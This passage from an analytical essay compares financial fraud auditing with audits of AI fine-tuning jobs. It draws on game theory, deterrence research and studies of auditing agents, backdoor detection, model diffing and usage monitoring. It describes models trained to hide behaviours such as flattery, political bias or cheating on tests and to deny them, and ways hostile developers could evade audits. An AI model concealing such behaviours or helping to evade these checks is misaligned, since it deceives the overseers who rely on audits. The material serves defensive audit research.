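If the agent has no stake in the result, the bias should move from the individual auditor to the organisation that configures the agent. Telling the agent who is paying should then make little difference to its scores if its settings stay the same. But an organisation that loses money on blocked jobs is more likely to choose higher cut-offs, shorter investigations or cheaper models.

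Researchers could test this by asking people to configure an agent for an imaginary provider. They would pay half the participants for each job the agent approved and the other half a flat fee. Within each half, they would tell some participants that an independent examiner would run the agent on jobs known to be harmful or harmless and reduce their pay for each mistake.

If the prediction is right, participants paid for approvals will choose settings that let more harmful jobs through, and the threat of re-checks will narrow the gap. If payment made no difference to the settings, the organisation's incentives would matter less than predicted. If agents with identical settings gave lower scores when told that the developer was paying, at least some of the bias would come from the agent.

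An outside body could run similar re-checks on a real provider by submitting known jobs through ordinary customer accounts. Suppose a provider reports that its agent catches 56% of harmful jobs, but the settings it uses in practice catch only 40%. A test with 100 varied harmful jobs would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, enough to reveal the gap. Training those 100 models would cost about $12,000 at the 2025 average price of $120 each. The outside body would also need to submit harmless jobs, or a provider could pass the test by flagging everything. The provider must also be unable to recognise the test jobs, or it could audit them more carefully than the rest.

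## Adversaries who adapt to the audit

A fixed audit procedure catches honest mistakes equally well every year, because the people who make them aren't trying to avoid it. Suppose an auditor visits 10 of a company's 50 warehouses each year. If a clerk miscounts the stock at one warehouse, the auditor has a 20% chance of visiting it, whether the auditor picks ten at random or always visits the same ten. If a manager invents stock, the chance is still 20% when the auditor picks at random, but it falls to zero when the auditor always visits the same ten, because the manager will use one of the other 40.

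At the height of the fraud at HealthSouth, a US hospital company, staff made more than 125,000 false entries a quarter. Each was below the amount the company's auditor treated as significant, so an auditor who checked every entry above that amount would have found none of them.

### A game between a manager and an auditor

For many years, theorists modelled an audit as a decision by the auditor alone, who faced errors that occurred with a fixed probability. *Signalling Game Models of the Auditing Process* (Cook, 1996) reviews the models that added the manager as a second player. In an early one, *Strategic Considerations in Auditing* (Fellingham and Newman, 1985), the manager chooses how much effort to put into the company's safeguards. The auditor chooses whether to pay to observe that effort, and whether to give a clean opinion.

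A smaller game with invented numbers shows how such models work. A manager either reports honestly or commits fraud. The auditor does either a basic audit, which never finds the fraud, or an extended one, which always does. Neither knows what the other will choose. Fraud gains the manager $2 million if the auditor misses it and costs the manager $6 million if the auditor finds it. An extended audit costs the auditor an extra $100,000, and a missed fraud costs the auditor $5 million in lawsuits and lost business.

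| | Basic audit | Extended audit |
|---|---|---|
| Manager is honest | Manager 0, auditor 0 | Manager 0, auditor −$0.1m |
| Manager commits fraud | Manager +$2m, auditor −$5m | Manager −$6m, auditor −$0.1m |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the auditor always does basic audits, the manager will commit fraud. The auditor should then switch to extended audits, which would make the manager honest. But an auditor with an honest manager can save $100,000 by going back to basic audits.

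The only stable outcome is for both players to randomise, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Let $q$ be the chance of an extended audit and $f$ the chance of fraud. The manager gains nothing on average from fraud when

$$2(1-q) - 6q = 0, \qquad \text{so } q = 25\%$$

and the auditor gains nothing on average from extending the audit when

$$5f = 0.1, \qquad \text{so } f = 2\%$$

At these values, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. If the auditor extended fewer than 25% of audits, the manager would always commit fraud. If the manager committed fraud more than 2% of the time, the auditor would always extend the audit.

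Cook describes a model by Stephen Hansen in which random testing is the cheapest way to limit theft by employees. Random testing can be worthwhile even when there is only one item to test, because its purpose here is to limit theft rather than to make a sample representative, as in ordinary sampling.

### Detection and deterrence move together

The auditor's detection rate in this game is 25%, because only extended audits find fraud. That rate depends on what the manager stands to gain and lose, and the amount of fraud depends on the auditor's costs. The table shows what happens when one number changes and both players adjust.

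| | Companies with fraud, per 1,000 | Detection rate | Undetected frauds, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 20 | 25% | 15 |
| Manager's penalty doubles to $12m | 20 | 14% | 17 |
| Extended audit's extra cost halves to $50,000 | 10 | 25% | 7.5 |

Doubling the manager's penalty doesn't reduce fraud, because the auditor responds by extending fewer audits. Making extended audits cheaper halves fraud but leaves the detection rate unchanged. Someone who judged auditors only by their detection rate would miss the improvement. Real auditors with a low detection rate could likewise be deterring a good deal of fraud, although the low rate doesn't prove that they are.

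If the auditor could make a binding promise to extend a random 26% of audits, the manager would lose money on average by committing fraud. The auditor would then spend an average of $26,000 per audit and face no fraud, compared with an expected cost of $100,000 in the original game. But once the manager is honest, the auditor is tempted to save the $26,000. An outside rule that requires unpredictable testing can make the promise believable.

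Later models separate fraud from error more carefully. *Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities* (Shibano, 1990) splits the audit risk model into one calculation for errors and another for fraud. For fraud, inherent risk and detection risk come from a game in which the manager chooses what figure to report, knowing that the auditor will test it. In Cook's own model, measures that reduce undetected errors can increase undetected fraud, because the auditor has to divide effort between the two.

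These models assume a lot about what the players know. *Discussion of Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities* (1990) questioned Shibano's fixed payoffs and the assumption that both sides share the same knowledge of the game. Real people also don't play exactly as predicted. In one experiment that Cook describes, a higher audit fee should have made no difference, but it increased both testing and detected fraud in the early rounds and reduced them towards the end. In laboratory versions of Fellingham and Newman's game, players often cooperated when the theory predicted they wouldn't. The models are therefore more useful for predicting which way behaviour will change than for predicting actual rates of fraud.

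### Whether auditors are unpredictable

In the US, the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13*, now numbered *AS 2301*, requires auditors to include some unpredictability when they select procedures, including those that respond to the risk of fraud. For example, an auditor might test accounts that are normally too small to matter, or count stock without warning.

The available research doesn't measure how often auditors comply, but it gives reason to doubt that they adapt well. Simon cites an earlier study in which auditors who judged the risk of fraud to be higher did not plan more effective procedures. The University of Waterloo's *Audit plans and fraud risk* (2021) reports that Tim Bauer and colleagues suggest auditors may know which evidence would help but fail to use that knowledge in their own plans.

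Auditors also tend to overlook how managers will respond to the audit plan. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* describes an experiment in which some participants played auditors and others played managers. The auditors concentrated on the accounts where honest mistakes were likely, and the managers misstated the apparently safe accounts more often. Auditors asked to predict the managers' response put more resources into those accounts.

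Auditors can behave much like those managers when their own work is checked. *Remembering fraud in the future* (2023) found that auditors were less likely to detect fraud in high-risk areas that they didn't expect regulators to inspect.

### Whether unpredictability deters managers

Qiu Chen, Khim Kelly and Steven Salterio tested deterrence on 171 experienced managers, according to the Smith School of Business' *Changes in Audit Attitudes Keep Managers Honest*. Each participant imagined running a division due for a less rigorous audit than the year before, then heard how auditors had treated other divisions and had a chance to manipulate reported income.

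Managers manipulated less when they heard that auditors had started to collect a different kind of evidence, such as outside confirmation of managers' claims. Hearing only that auditors had tested more projects in the usual way, or only that they had become more skeptical, made no difference, but hearing both did deter manipulation. Managers seem to have worried because they could no longer predict the audit, though they were responding to an imaginary job with no real penalty.

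A warning can deter fraud and make the remaining fraud harder to find. Chez Sealy and Chad Simon told managers how much thought their auditors gave to what managers might do. Managers with more strategic auditors were less likely to commit fraud, but those who still committed it tried harder to hide it, according to the University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand*. Utah State University's *New Study Finds Audit “Signals” Can Deter Fraud Before It Happens* (2025) reports that the managers saw less risk in fraud when auditors seemed to be repeating last year's steps.

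Such a warning can be worthwhile even if the detection rate falls. For example, if it cut the number of frauds from 20 to 10 and the detection rate from 25% to 10%, undetected frauds would fall from 15 to 9.

Evidence of deterrence from real companies is weaker. *Does Mandatory Auditing Reduce Fraud?* (Alexeyeva, Frii and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 6,000 very small, bankrupt Swedish companies from before and after Sweden made audits voluntary for such firms, and found no consistent evidence that audits reduced fraud. But firms that choose an audit may differ from those that don't. Swedish auditors must also report suspected crimes, so audits could expose some frauds while preventing others. At firms this small, the owner often commits the fraud, sometimes by not keeping books, so the result may not apply to large companies.

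### Many fine-tuning jobs under many names

A listed company has one audit a year, usually by a firm it knows, and its managers can't easily take on new identities. A hostile developer might submit many fine-tuning jobs under different names, and each job would be another chance to get a harmful model past the audit.

Suppose an auditing agent detects every harmful job with the same probability, 56.2%, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of three harmful jobs passes is then

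$$1 - 0.562^3 \approx 82\%$$

If the provider permanently bans the developer at the first detection, the developer gets an average of 0.78 jobs through before the ban:

$$0.438 + 0.438^2 + 0.438^3 + \dots = \frac{0.438}{0.562} \approx 0.78$$

Even with the ban, the first job has a 43.8% chance of passing, and the developer may want only one harmful model. A fraudulent manager, by contrast, usually has to deceive the auditor again the next year.

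The agent that Egler and colleagues tested caught some classes of attack much more often than others, so the assumption of a constant detection rate is wrong. Suppose it caught half of all attack types 90% of the time and the other half 22.4% of the time. The average would still be 56.2%, but a developer who used only the second half would have a 99% chance of getting at least one of three jobs through, and would get an average of about 3.5 jobs through before a ban. Attempts are also not independent. When the agent audited one job ten times, it tended to repeat the same mistake, so a developer whose job passed once could probably get a similar one through.

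The ban also works only if the provider recognises a developer who comes back. If accounts are free, a banned developer can open another and continue.

### Penalties and identity checks

Let $d$ be the detection rate, $G$ the developer's gain from a harmful job that passes, and $P$ the developer's loss when the provider catches one. The developer loses money on average by trying if

$$dP > (1-d)G, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{P}{G} > \frac{1-d}{d}$$

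The right-hand side is the odds of escaping detection. At a detection rate of 56.2%, those odds are 0.78, so the penalty must be worth at least 78% of the gain. The manager in the earlier game faced a penalty three times the gain, so a detection rate of 25% was enough to deter him or her. A developer who loses only a free account has a $P$ close to zero, and no detection rate below 100% would deter them.

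*The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection* (Patterson, Smith and Tiras, 2018) models a two-year game in which the same odds determine how much fraud a dishonest manager commits. The game ends when the auditor finds fraud. An auditor who expects to stay for both years works harder in the first, and less fraud goes undetected over the two years than when the auditor changes. A provider that can link a developer's jobs could similarly use what it learned from earlier audits, but it loses that advantage whenever the developer takes a new name.

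Dassiou and Glycopantis (2019) argue in *The importance of reputation in the auditing of companies* that penalties need to exist but that their size is not critical. However, their game assumes that the penalty for detected fraud exceeds the gain. Closing a fine-tuning customer's account may not outweigh what the customer gains by deceiving the auditor.

Identity checks add to the cost of replacing a banned account. At a constant detection rate $d$, a developer loses an average of $d/(1-d)$ accounts for each harmful job that passes, or about 1.3 when $d$ is 56.2%. The table shows the average cost of those accounts at two invented prices.

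| Cost of obtaining a new account | 56.2% detection | 80% detection |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $13 | $40 |
| $5,000 | $6,400 | $20,000 |

If accounts are cheap, a much better detector adds only $27 to the developer's costs. Stronger identity checks would add thousands of dollars even with the existing detector, and the effects of the two improvements multiply. Checking identities also lets a provider report a developer to the authorities, which could be a far greater deterrent than losing an account.

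Strict bans would hurt honest customers too. If the false positive rate is 1% and false alarms are independent, a customer who submits 50 harmless jobs has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. This is another reason to confirm a flag before closing an account. The provider also has to decide how much to explain about a flag, because details that help an honest customer fix a dataset also show a hostile developer what the audit detected.

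Deterrence also complicates the choice of a cut-off for risk scores. *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004) compares two ways for a firm to set its fraud-detection software, one that assumes fraudsters won't react and one that assumes they will. A provider that assumes the share of harmful jobs is fixed might see very few and relax its audit to save money. If there were few because the audit deterred people from submitting them, more would then arrive.

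### Known attacks and developers who study the audit

The auditing agent's 56.2% detection rate comes from attacks that researchers published before the agent existed. Their designers often tried to evade content filters, but not an agent that could read the data and question the model. But most managers who commit accounting fraud know that an auditor will examine their accounts. Financial auditors' low detection rate therefore already includes the effect of adaptation, while the agent's rate mostly doesn't.

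Egler and colleagues expect adversaries to develop new attacks in response to the agent. Its published code and instructions help other researchers test it but also make the procedure easier for adversaries to study. The agent's choices vary from audit to audit, but repeated audits still missed the same jobs.

Adaptation could be particularly damaging because the auditing agent relies on hints. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained pairs of similar models, with a harmful behaviour hidden in one model of each pair, and another team tried to identify which model it was. For language models, the second team needed hints about the behaviour before its methods worked. The auditing agent gets such hints from the training data, and a developer who understands the audit has a strong incentive to leave fewer of them.

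Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls a model's training can hide behaviours that no feasible number of test questions would reveal. This theoretical result does not directly cover a provider that runs the training itself and can read the data.

A detection rate measured on known attacks should therefore overstate the rate against developers who have studied the audit. To test this, researchers could ask two equally skilled teams to create 100 varied harmful jobs each, in a closed setting. One team would know only the provider's public rules, while the other could also study the audit and its past verdicts. An independent examiner would check that the two teams' models were equally dangerous, using tests that the agent doesn't have. The agent would then audit all 200 jobs, with a cut-off set beforehand to give a 1% false positive rate on separate harmless jobs.

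Training the 200 models would cost about $24,000 at the 2025 average price. If the agent caught 56% of the first team's jobs and 40% of the second's, the gap would be larger than chance could easily explain. If it caught both teams' jobs equally often, the prediction would be wrong, at least for developers with that much skill and time. The second team might also find that its best-hidden models were too weak to pass the examiner's check. The audit would then have limited the harm even without detecting more jobs, so the researchers should report how many attempts the team abandoned.

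## Changes that raise detection

Auditors might catch more fraud if they discussed it as a team, thought like fraud specialists or let a computer pick out suspicious accounts. Researchers have tested all three remedies, but mostly on invented cases or old frauds, so they usually report gains in ideas or risk ratings rather than in frauds caught. Each remedy has a rough counterpart for AI auditing agents, where planted cases make the effect easier to measure.

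### Discussing fraud as a team

US standards require the audit team to hold a brainstorming session in every audit. Everyone from the lead partner to new staff takes part, according to Beasley and Jenkins in the *Journal of Accountancy*. The team considers what fraud risks the company may have, and the session is also meant to remind members to stay skeptical.

*Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment* (Carpenter, 2007) reports an experiment on such sessions. Auditors first worked alone, listing ideas and rating the risk of fraud, and then met as a team. The teams produced fewer ideas overall but more good ones, including some that no member had thought of alone. Their risk ratings also rose, especially when the case contained fraud, which suggests that the sessions did more than make everyone more suspicious.

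A higher risk rating helps auditors catch fraud only if they then choose better tests, and in earlier research auditors who saw more risk often didn't. Real brainstorming sessions may also be worse than those in the experiment. According to Landis, Jerris and Braswell, the PCAOB complained in January 2007 that firms were falling short of the brainstorming requirements. *Problems to Avoid When Brainstorming Fraud Risks*, published nine years after the rule, describes the sessions as still problematic in practice.

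For agents, the nearest counterpart is to run several audits and pool the findings. Anthropic tested this in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, using a model trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. A single agent identified the goal 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When an outer agent combined the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42%. The lead agent in the 2025 fine-tuning experiment brought a similar improvement.

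The gain is large but has a limit. If runs succeeded independently, just four of them would include at least one success 43% of the time:

$$1 - 0.87^4 \approx 43\%$$

Pooling many agents therefore worked about as well as running four independent agents and always recognising when one had succeeded. Either the agents tended to miss the same clues, or the outer agent sometimes overlooked a correct answer. The 42% success rate may also overstate how well the agents would do on new models, because Anthropic developed them on the same hidden-goal model it used to test them.

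### Thinking like a fraud specialist

An auditor usually asks whether documents support a transaction, while a fraud specialist assumes that a dishonest manager could have produced perfect documents and asks whether the transaction took place. *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Fraud Specialist and Audit Mindsets* (Chui, 2010) tested whether people could adopt the specialist's way of thinking by putting 85 accounting students into one mindset or the other before they assessed a company with either a high or a low risk of fraud. The specialist mindset improved their assessments.

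This result comes from a laboratory experiment with students, and it concerns risk assessment, not detection. It also doesn't show what real specialists would add to an audit. Earlier studies found that specialists noticed more warning signs than auditors did when the risk was high, but didn't establish how the two groups compared when the risk was low, so the specialists may have just been more suspicious of everyone. For experienced auditors, the strongest result of this kind still comes from the short instruction about deception, which researchers have also tested only in an experiment.

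A prompt can give an agent a specialist's mindset, as the 2025 auditing agent's prompt in effect did. But every version of that agent had the same kind of instructions, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed.

### Predicting fraud from published accounts

A computer can score every listed company each year from its published figures, and auditors or regulators can then investigate the highest scores. *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (2020), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises a prominent attempt that Yang Bao and four co-authors published that year. Their program combined many simple models and used 28 figures directly from company accounts. The usual method applied logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, to 14 financial ratios that experts had chosen.

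The researchers trained the program on earlier years and tested it on 2003 to 2008. It had an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.672 for the older method. They also counted how many frauds fell in the top 1% of scores each year, since nobody could investigate every suspicious company. The program found 16 and the older method nine.

*Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (Walker, 2021) showed that much of this advantage came from a flaw in the data. Many frauds last several years, so the same fraud could appear in both the training years and the test years. The program could then recognise a company already labelled as fraudulent in the training data. The original researchers had meant to remove such overlaps by matching each fraud's identification number, but 17 of the 413 cases had two numbers, so the matching missed them. Those cases supplied 10 of the 16 successes.

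Bao, Ke and colleagues (2021) defended their results in *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"*, but published a correction the next year. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, sets out the successive counts:

| Frauds in the top 1% of scores, 2003–2008 | Machine learning | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 16 | 9 |
| The researchers' correction | 10 | 8 |
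| Walker's later count | 8 | 8 |

On a second measure, which also scores how highly frauds rank within that top 1%, the corrected program did worse than the older method. Gow argues that this overturns the paper's central finding. The researchers called the problem a coding error, but Walker disputes that description. The journal closed its inquiry in 2023 without establishing misconduct, according to Klein (2023), who criticises it in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*.

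Even the corrected program could help auditors decide where to look. Walker's figures imply that it flagged about 356 company-years, so 10 correct flags would be 2.8% of the total, about four times the 0.7% rate of known fraud in the full dataset. The other 346 would point to companies with no SEC fraud case for that year, though some of those may have been undiscovered frauds. The program was trained on SEC enforcement cases, so it predicts which frauds the SEC will pursue rather than which companies are committing fraud.

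Later results are mixed. *Financial statement fraud detection via large language models* (2025) and *Predicting material misstatements using machine learning* both report improvements over other methods. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* compared nine machine-learning methods with logistic regression on 48,746 yearly records of Chinese companies and found that no method was consistently best. Regulators had labelled about 14% of those records as fraud, 20 times the share in the US data, so a score that works in one country may be of little use in another.

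Reading what managers say may add little information beyond the figures. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) compared 109 calls that companies held with analysts before restating their accounts with 218 calls by similar companies. A program that read the transcripts had an AUROC of 0.628. Predictions based on public facts, such as a company's size, losses and changes of auditor, had an AUROC of 0.651, and adding the transcripts did not detectably improve them.

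A large language model did slightly better, at 0.665, but it could name the company in 66% of the transcripts even after the researchers hid the names. The model was released after the restatements, so its training data may have included them. Given only the company's name and the date of the call, it still scored 0.651. The 2025 auditing agent may have had a similar advantage when it recognised the backdoor.

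*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 294 misleading passages from the filings of companies that the SEC had pursued. The best model called 24.5% of them misleading, and GPT-5.5 only 4.1%. In a separate task with 34 cases, the models saw the original figures, the corrected figures and the managers' explanation, and every model called at least 97% of the explanations misleading. Neither task included honest companies, so the false positive rates are unknown. Still, the results fit the idea that having a clean version for comparison, such as a provider's original model, greatly improves detection.

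### Auditing models that conceal their behaviour

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to find out which tools help an agent most. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained half the models on example conversations that showed the behaviour and half on documents that described it. They then trained all 56 not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest. The document-trained models admitted it in response to about 51% of test prompts before this last step, and about 2% after the stronger method.

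The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model but had no access to the training data or to the original model for comparison. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. They ran 16 investigations of every model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
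| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Answers from a version pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

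The helper was another model that wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. The techniques were useless without this helper, largely because the agent didn't use them properly. In two-thirds of the investigations where raw text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

A tool can produce good evidence when researchers test it alone and still not help an agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Some tools distracted the agent. For example, models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases the agent had a good clue and didn't understand it. One tool showed that a model was representing the format of programming-contest problems. The model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on programming tests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding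 instead of testing for cheating. Human auditors may fail in a similar way when they plan their own tests.

Tools that read a model's internal activations helped with some behaviours. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent identified this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain words. But no activation-reading tool matched the best helper-assisted tools overall.

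How researchers trained a model mattered as much as the tools. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with weaker concealment training, but 22.2% of the time on conversation-trained models with stronger concealment training. In that second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. All 56 models had something to find, so these results don't include a false positive rate.

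### Comparing a model before and after training

A provider can also look for what the training changed inside the model. A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that compares the model's activations before and after fine-tuning.

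The researchers give both models the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer they subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, for each of the first five tokens. Then they average over the samples:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

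Here $h_{i,j}$ is the list of activations for token $j$ of sample $i$, and $N$ is 10,000. Differences specific to one sample mostly average out, leaving a constant shift that the fine-tuning added whatever the text was about.

This push is a list of numbers, so the researchers interpret it in two ways. They insert it into a model and see which words the model then predicts. They also add a stronger version of it while the fine-tuned model answers everyday requests, which makes the answers resemble the training data. For example, when they did this to a model that had learned to give risky financial advice, it answered a request for a joke by recommending high-growth stocks.

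An agent with this information and five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. One of the 33 had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, as in subliminal learning, and the words that came out included "cat" and "kitty". The agent identified the trait without asking the model anything. This was a single model with a harmless trait, but the method found a clue that a reader could not have seen in the training data.

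Another approach compares the weights directly and needs no text at all. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones in each layer and splits the difference into separate directions:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

When a layer's input points along $v_i$, the fine-tuning adds a component along $u_i$ to the layer's output, with strength $\sigma_i$. The few directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ often correspond to what the model learned in fine-tuning. Examining them could expose a backdoor even if the auditor never guesses its trigger, because the weights have changed whether or not the trigger is used.

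*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested a related method on the AuditBench models, keeping only the strongest direction of change. This method greatly outperformed earlier ones on the document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on the conversation-trained models, which were also harder to audit by chat.

It is not yet clear which comparison works best, because the methods have been tested in different ways. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers tested the weight method on single inputs to backdoored models and measured a false positive rate. They tested the activation method on whole models without backdoors and graded an agent's description. A third method, *Diff Mining* (2026), compares the two models' scores for possible next words.

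Finding a change is also easier than recognising it as harmful. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model judged other models one at a time. It flagged two of the 17 with backdoors and none of the 21 clean ones. It often found the changed output but wouldn't call it a backdoor unless it also found the trigger. With only 21 clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 16%.

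*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares a new job's weight changes with those from known harmful jobs, much as fraud prediction compares a company with known fraud cases. Its tests include harmful data that shares no prompts with the reference jobs, to guard against the kind of overlap that inflated the 2020 fraud results.

### Why the traces may be unusually clear

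Most of these test models learned one narrow thing, which probably makes the change easier to find. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions during training by favouring baking all the time, even when the text is about something else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* tested this by removing this constant bias from three models trained on false facts. All three became worse at predicting their training data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

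Training on broader data leaves a weaker trace. Models tuned for general conversation showed little or no trace, and mixing unrelated text into a narrow dataset greatly weakened it, though in some models the mixing also weakened what the training was meant to teach. The 91% success rate therefore may not apply to a harmful job whose dataset covers many subjects.

Narrow training is also common among honest customers. A pharmacy's model might show a strong trace of medicine, from which an agent could learn what the job was about but not whether it was dangerous. The 33 models were all built to have unusual properties, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary jobs would cause false alarms. Tests of accounting software have a similar problem. According to *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), researchers typically plant a few kinds of odd entry in one organisation's books,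 and software that finds those may do much worse elsewhere.

### Substitutes for tips

Tips expose more workplace fraud than any other source, but they have no direct equivalent before a fine-tuned model is released. The model has no users yet who could notice anything strange, and one person can prepare the whole job without colleagues who might report it.

After release, a provider can monitor how people use the model. This is promising because a hostile developer eventually has to request the behavior they trained into the model, and on a hosted service that request passes through the provider's computers. For example, the developer can hide a trigger phrase from the audit but has to type it to benefit from it. *Watch the Weights* describes a method that finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's weights, then flags inputs that activate one of them unusually strongly.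 In tests on backdoored models, the method stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate below 1.2%.

That rate applies to each input, so a model that receives 10,000 innocent requests a day could produce up to 120 false alarms a day. The provider could run a second check on those requests before releasing the answers. This protection doesn't work if the developer can download the weights.

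An outside auditor has a different worry, that the developer will change the model after the audit. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test that needs only the ability to send prompts. The auditor gives the same prompts to the approved model and the current one, and a program scores each answer for a behaviour such as toxicity. The test then works like a series of bets that the two sets of scores differ. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1, which grows when the bets succeed. If the model hasn't changed, the stake $W_t$ is unlikely ever to grow large:

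$$\Pr(W_t \text{ ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the auditor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. The 5% limit holds however often the auditor checks, so the test suits monitoring with no fixed end. Richter and colleagues tried the test on models whose safety training they had removed. For one family of models, it detected almost 80% of even the least changed versions within 2,000 prompts. But it detects only changes that appear on the chosen prompts, so it would probably miss a backdoor.

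Reports from users could help when a model harms the people who use it. If the hospital's model gave dangerous advice, a doctor might notice and complain. User reports help much less when the developer is the only user and wants the harmful answers. The closest equivalent of the workers who report fraud would be the developer's employees, who could also warn the provider, but only if the developer has employees who know about the job and have a safe way to report it. There appears to be no published data on how many harmful fine-tuning jobs either source exposes.

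### What the developer can still influence

In finance, all three remedies can leave the auditor working from material that managers prepared. A brainstorming team starts from what it knows about the company, and a prediction program reads the published accounts, which a dishonest manager has already altered. The specialist mindset is the most promising here because it directs the auditor to consider whether an event took place.

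For agents, the gains from pooling and better questioning depend mainly on the model's answers, which the developer can shape through training. Those gains nearly disappeared on the AuditBench models with the most effective concealment. Comparing weights or activations is safer in a provider-run audit, although the developer still has some influence over how easy the change is to interpret, because they choose the data that causes it. Monitoring after release is harder to avoid because the evidence comes from the developer's own use of the model. The only things the developer cannot influence at all are the original model and any secret re-checks like those in Gujarat.

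Evidence from comparing weights is hard to fake, but it can also be hard to understand. It helped least on the conversation-trained models, where reading the dataset might have worked better. Each of those models learned its behaviour from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. A provider's agent that opened 20 at random would have about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing no demonstrations, although it would still have to recognise a subtle behaviour. Researchers could test whether the data helps by giving the AuditBench agent each model's training data and adding harmless models to measure false alarms. If the agent's success on the hardest models stayed near 22%, access to the data would help much less than the 2025 experiment suggests.

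## What a clean audit result tells the people who rely on it

Even much better audits would miss some fraud, and the people who rely on them would not know which audits had failed. Investors see the auditor's opinion but very little of the work behind it. Someone using a fine-tuned model would see, at most, a notice that it had passed an audit. Both groups may assume the audit covered more than it did.

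### The expectation gap

The expectation gap is the difference between what the public thinks an audit delivers and what auditors deliver or are required to deliver. Carl Liggio wrote about it in 1974, comparing the performance that accountants and users of accounts each expected. In 1978 the Cohen Commission, which the US profession had set up to study auditors' responsibilities, extended the definition. Lee and Ali write in *The 'Knowledge Gap' and 'Deficient Performance Gap' between Auditors and Corporate Managers* that the commission also asked whether the public wanted more than auditors could reasonably accomplish.

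In 1993 Brenda Porter defined the audit expectation gap as the difference between what society expects of auditors and how it thinks they perform. *Impact of Audit Education on Perceptions of Deficient Auditor Performance* explains that she thought earlier definitions were too narrow because they overlooked substandard work by auditors. She divided the gap into unreasonable expectations, deficient standards and deficient performance.

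Suppose investors are angry that an auditor missed $50 million of fake sales. If they wanted a guarantee against fraud, which no auditor could give at a realistic price, their expectation was unreasonable. If an affordable check would have exposed the fraud but no rule required it, the standards were deficient. If the rules required the check and the auditor did it badly, the auditor's performance was deficient.

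In 1989, Porter surveyed New Zealanders, including auditors, company officers, financial analysts, lawyers, journalists and members of the public, about 30 duties that auditors might have. She attributed 50% of the audit expectation gap to deficient standards, 34% to unreasonable expectations and 16% to deficient performance, according to Quick's (2020) literature review, *The audit expectation gap*. By deficient standards, she meant that auditors had no duty to do work they could reasonably have done.

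A 2017 survey in Libya produced almost the same split (49%, 36% and 15%). Other repeat studies agree less closely. In 2004 Porter and Catherine Gowthorpe found gaps of similar size in the UK and New Zealand, but the main cause was unreasonable expectations in the UK and deficient standards in New Zealand. They found that the gap had narrowed over time. In 2009 Porter and two other colleagues, using a longer list of 55 responsibilities, found that the gap had narrowed substantially in the UK but widened slightly in New Zealand.

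Deficient performance usually makes the smallest contribution, but these surveys measure how well people think auditors perform, and most people have no way to tell how well they actually perform. If the public knew that auditors probably expose fewer than one in ten of the large frauds in published accounts, it might rate them much lower. Quick also warns that survey participants can easily guess what the researchers are looking for, which may bias their answers.

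Fraud is the subject on which surveys most often find a gap between what people expect from an audit and what it provides. In a 1994 survey of US investors, 47% wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material errors, and 71% wanted the same assurance about material fraud, which auditors are less able to detect.

### Whose job it is to find fraud

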